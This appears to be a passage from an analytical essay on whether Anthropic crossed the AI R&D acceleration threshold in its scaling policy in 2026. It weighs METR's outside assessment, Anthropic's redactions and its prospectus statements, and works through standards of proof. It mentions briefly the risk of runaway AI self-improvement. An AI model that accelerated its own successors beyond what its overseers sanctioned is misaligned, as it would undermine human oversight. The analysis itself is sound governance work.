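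Anthropic concluded publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It also had a private version of this assessment, which METR later read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

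METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. Over a year, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is about 11 days of progress at the old pace, and no measure of AI capability is that precise. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

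Anthropic's public statement matched its central estimate, so it wasn't false. But a reader would naturally have taken "not yet" to mean the company was clearly below the threshold. An outsider who asked only whether Anthropic was sincere would have missed the problem. Asking for the estimate and its range would have been more useful.

An earlier outside review might have revealed this. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested one for the August report, but Mowshowitz noted at the time that it had not. METR's review came out on 5 November, almost three months after the report, as part of a separate investigation. In it, METR judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the threshold.

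Under the policy, the threshold is crossed only if Anthropic observes or expects the doubling itself, though AI need only be a plausible cause of it. Anthropic could therefore have privately considered a doubling plausible in August and still have applied the policy's wording correctly when it concluded that it had not crossed the threshold.

That defence is weaker for the "expected" claim. By August, Anthropic knew more about its next models than the public did. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company finished training an unreleased model, codenamed Model 2, in July and another, Model 3, in August or September. With its pace already close to double and stronger models on the way, Anthropic had some reason to expect a doubling. Outsiders can't tell how Anthropic weighed this in August.

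### The autumn system cards

On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Its system card included a summary of tests by METR (2026). METR assessed whether using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate Anthropic's AI research, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR had 10 business days to test Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Anthropic could edit the summary, but METR approved the final version.

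METR said it had not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, so a judge should not count the summary as an outside opinion on whether Anthropic had crossed the acceleration threshold. Testing one model for two weeks can show whether it is good at research tasks, but not how quickly a company has improved over a year.

thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives two figures from Anthropic's autumn system cards. The card for Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and a card for a Haiku model (the smaller models in the Claude family) put it at about 1.7. The first figure is a minimum, so it is compatible with a doubling. The second is below two, but it left out recent unreleased models. When METR added those, the estimate rose to about 1.9.

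A more basic weakness of system cards as evidence here is that each card assesses one model, while the threshold concerns the pace of progress from one model to the next. Anthropic's newest models also weren't on sale, so anyone who followed only public releases had an out-of-date record. According to thezvi, one could reasonably read the public models alone as showing one jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress.

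### What METR saw inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most important evidence in the case. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. thezvi quotes its list of what Anthropic shared, which included:

- benchmark and index scores for unreleased models;
- records of computing power and of how efficiently the company used it;
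- staff numbers, and which employees had contributed to which advances;
- surveys in which each team estimated how much AI helped;
- counts of code written, and spending on AI agents over time;
- about 15 interviews with key staff, which excluded particularly sensitive topics.

In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR also never tried the unreleased models, and Brinsa reports METR didn't ask to. Not testing the models matters less here than it would for a hacking threshold, because the best evidence of a company's pace is in its records. But METR depended on Anthropic for the benchmark scores behind its main estimate.

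Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure had been 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and some of the team disagreed with it.

METR had not expected to find a marked acceleration. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German repost of the report's summary, includes METR's explanation of why one would be surprising. Progress usually gets harder as the easy improvements run out, and it depends heavily on computing power, so other inputs would have to grow remarkably to double the pace. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to thezvi. A finding that contradicts the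 investigators' expectations deserves some extra weight, since they are less likely to have gone looking for it.

The main public evidence was Anthropic's capability index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If that interval covered all the uncertainty, there would be roughly a 40% chance that the true figure was above two.

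However, the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these fit the data about equally well. That range runs from almost no change to well past the threshold, so the index alone can't settle the "observed" claim, although it makes some acceleration very likely.

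The baseline adds to the doubt, because METR acknowledged that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow. If a more typical baseline were 15% faster, the multiple of 1.9 would fall to about 1.65. However, NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years from October 2023. That comparison starts five months earlier and still gives a doubling.

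The unreleased models helped to rule out the possibility that Mythos was a lucky jump, in which case later models should have fallen back towards the old trend. Anthropic finished training three more models between July and October, and their scores made a lasting change look more plausible. METR dated each model by when most Anthropic employees got access to it, which avoids confusing a delay in release with a delay in progress.

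METR also said its estimate might be too high because the index favours tasks that are easy to check. It said the estimate might instead be too low because some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and because the index has sometimes understated gains in models' practical usefulness.

### How much of the increase came from AI

METR was confident that Anthropic had not sped up by growing its training compute faster than before, which removes the explanation that was hardest to exclude from outside. Hiring was another possible cause, and one researcher told METR it was probably the biggest factor. METR thought that causes other than AI had played a large role in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the increase by October 2026. Its subjective estimate was roughly 80%. Anthropic's own staff had no consensus.

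If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2. AI has then made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2/1.2). By this measure AI has not doubled the pace, although the pace has doubled compared with Anthropic's own past, mostly because of AI.

Benzinga describes Anthropic's "factor of 2" in the August report as a comparison with research without AI, but Anthropic's policy compares the pace with the past and requires only that AI plausibly be a substantial cause. Even if Anthropic was right, it was answering a slightly different question from the one in its policy.

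The requirement about the cause is easy to meet, because AI could plausibly be a substantial cause even if an estimate of 80% were far too high. The verdict therefore depends almost entirely on whether the pace had doubled or soon would.

METR also asked how staff experienced the change. One researcher said that programming a single idea could once take up to two days, so staff skipped some experiments. With AI's help, the researcher said, they now tried far more ideas. This account is useful because it describes how AI could speed up research, but it doesn't show how many of the extra experiments led to better models.

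Anthropic staff voted with emoji in informal Slack polls on how much more productive AI made them. The average for the most capable internal model was about 12 times. The Indian Express notes that this was double the figure staff had given a few months earlier for Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and a judge should too, since colleagues could presumably see each other's votes and people are poor at estimating their own speed. If productivity had really doubled in a few months, METR's estimates of the pace of progress should probably have risen noticeably. They hardly moved, from 1.97 based on the August report to about 2 in October, though METR calculated the two figures differently.

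### Anthropic's redactions

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. METR states that Anthropic let it share the report's highest-level conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to thezvi, the redacted evidence included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could say where redactions affected its findings. It concluded that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement much more than it considered ideal.

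Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the Responsible Scaling Policy, replied the same day. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his post. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. But he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the dangers METR worries about.

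This is a good reason to withhold the methods behind the speed-up but a weaker one to withhold estimates of its size, since a competitor would learn much less from those. KSL reports that the redactions also limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates. Anthropic could give the full report to a government body, as developers can do with sensitive test results. thezvi goes further and suggests that Congress subpoena it.

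The redactions prevent outsiders from examining the unpublished evidence behind METR's overall estimate, though they can still examine the assumptions behind the index result. To judge the overall estimate, they have to rely on METR's record and its freedom to disagree with Anthropic, which it used when it criticised the August report. Even full publication might not have settled the matter, because METR's team found much of the redacted evidence open to several interpretations.

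Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and describes the investigators as her colleagues, read their report alongside Anthropic's policy and wrote that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Her opinion helps interpret the policy, but it adds very little evidence about the pace of progress because it relies on the same investigation.

### Whether Anthropic's statements conflict

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR finished its work. Zinner compares what the company wrote about the threshold in three documents:

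| Document | Statement | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Amended prospectus, by early November | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold | The company in the near future |
| Mythos 5.2 system card, 9 November | The model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" | One released model |
| Second amendment to the prospectus, 10 November | Anthropic has determined that it has met the threshold | Expected models and the company's overall pace |

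Zinner argues that the last two statements, made only a day apart, can both be true even though they look contradictory. The reason is in the second amendment, where Anthropic wrote that it based its determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The policy's phrase "observe or expect" allows this, so Mythos 5.2 could fall short while the company still expected its successors to double the pace.

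The first two statements are also compatible, because "may imminently meet" is a warning about the future and the card concerns a model that already exists. The change from "may imminently meet" to "have met" is larger, but Anthropic could have made its determination between those two statements.

The phrase "our overall rate of progress" might still mean either that the pace had already doubled or only that it was rising towards a doubling. The second amendment therefore supports the "expected" claim much more clearly than the "observed" one. A headline saying that AI had doubled Anthropic's pace would have overstated what the company told investors.

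The legal penalties for misleading investors make the amendment more credible. But a company about to sell shares also has a reason to disclose too much, because investors are more likely to sue over a risk it hid than over one it exaggerated. METR had also published its assessment five days earlier, which would have made it awkward to keep saying only that a crossing might be imminent.

The amendment is also not independent of METR's assessment. Both rely on Anthropic's internal data, so if the company had miscalculated its index, both could be wrong. The amendment mainly adds evidence about what Anthropic expects from models that METR never tested.

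### What happened later in November

McCandlish had promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its policy. The second amendment included the verdict but not that analysis, which could show whether Anthropic thinks the pace has already doubled, and on which measure. On 30 November, The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters report on new restrictions at the company, still cited METR for the pace of progress.

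On 20 November, METR staff published new tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Tests like these can show whether public models are quickly getting better at research tasks, but not how fast Anthropic's unreleased models are improving.

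Amodei described the restrictions in the second part of his essay on pacing the frontier. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay. He also said current models could not yet build their successors without people, but might be able to soon.

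A costly delay is usually better evidence of a company's beliefs than a statement is. This one adds little, because Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September and might have delayed the model even if Anthropic had not crossed the threshold.

The delay also shows a weakness in a threshold based on pace. Suppose Anthropic would otherwise make two years' progress in a year, but a pause stops that progress for six weeks. It would then make 2 × 46/52, or about 1.8, years' progress and fall back below the threshold, even though its models would be just as able to accelerate research and it could resume the faster pace whenever it chose. A slowdown that Anthropic imposed on itself is therefore not proof that the November determination was wrong.

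### What each standard of proof would have concluded

To apply a standard of proof, a judge needs a probability. The figures here are rough, and another judge could reasonably choose different ones.

In August, the sharp rise in Anthropic's index and its staff's reported gains might have justified a prior of 40%. If the company's "not yet" had the same likelihood ratio as the denial in the earlier invented example (0.42), the probability would fall to about 22%. Someone who had read the private report would have known that the central estimate was just below two and more likely too high than too low, so about 40% would have been fairer.

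By November, METR's best estimate was that the pace had increased by a factor of about two, so the chance that it had already doubled was about 50%. The "expected" claim was more likely to be true, because METR had found no bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, though it was not confident about this, and Anthropic expected the threshold to be crossed. Assuming a 70% chance that the pace would double soon if it had not already, the probability that at least one of the two claims was true was 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7, or 85%. Requiring AI to be a plausible cause hardly lowers these figures.

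| Standard | August, public evidence (22%) | August, with the private report (40%) | November, already doubled (50%) | November, doubled or expected to (85%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond reasonable doubt (95%) | Not crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| Clear and convincing evidence (75%) | Not crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed | Crossed |
| Balance of probabilities (over 50%) | Not crossed | Not crossed | Too close to call | Crossed |
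| Cannot rule out (5%) | Crossed | Crossed | Crossed | Crossed |

The private report would not have changed the August verdict under any of these four standards, but it would have mattered to a judge whose standard lay between 22% and 40%. If crossing the threshold had required a halt to development, and the judge thought a halt justified above 40%, as in the earlier example, the public evidence would have fallen well short of justifying one, and the private report would have made the decision close.

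At this threshold, Anthropic's policy calls for measures such as central logs of critical development work and an outside review of the company's account of the risks, rather than a halt. Taking these measures unnecessarily would do much less harm than missing the start of runaway self-improvement, so a low standard of proof is appropriate. By that standard, the public evidence was already strong enough in August for Anthropic to start taking them, nearly three months before it announced that it had met the threshold.
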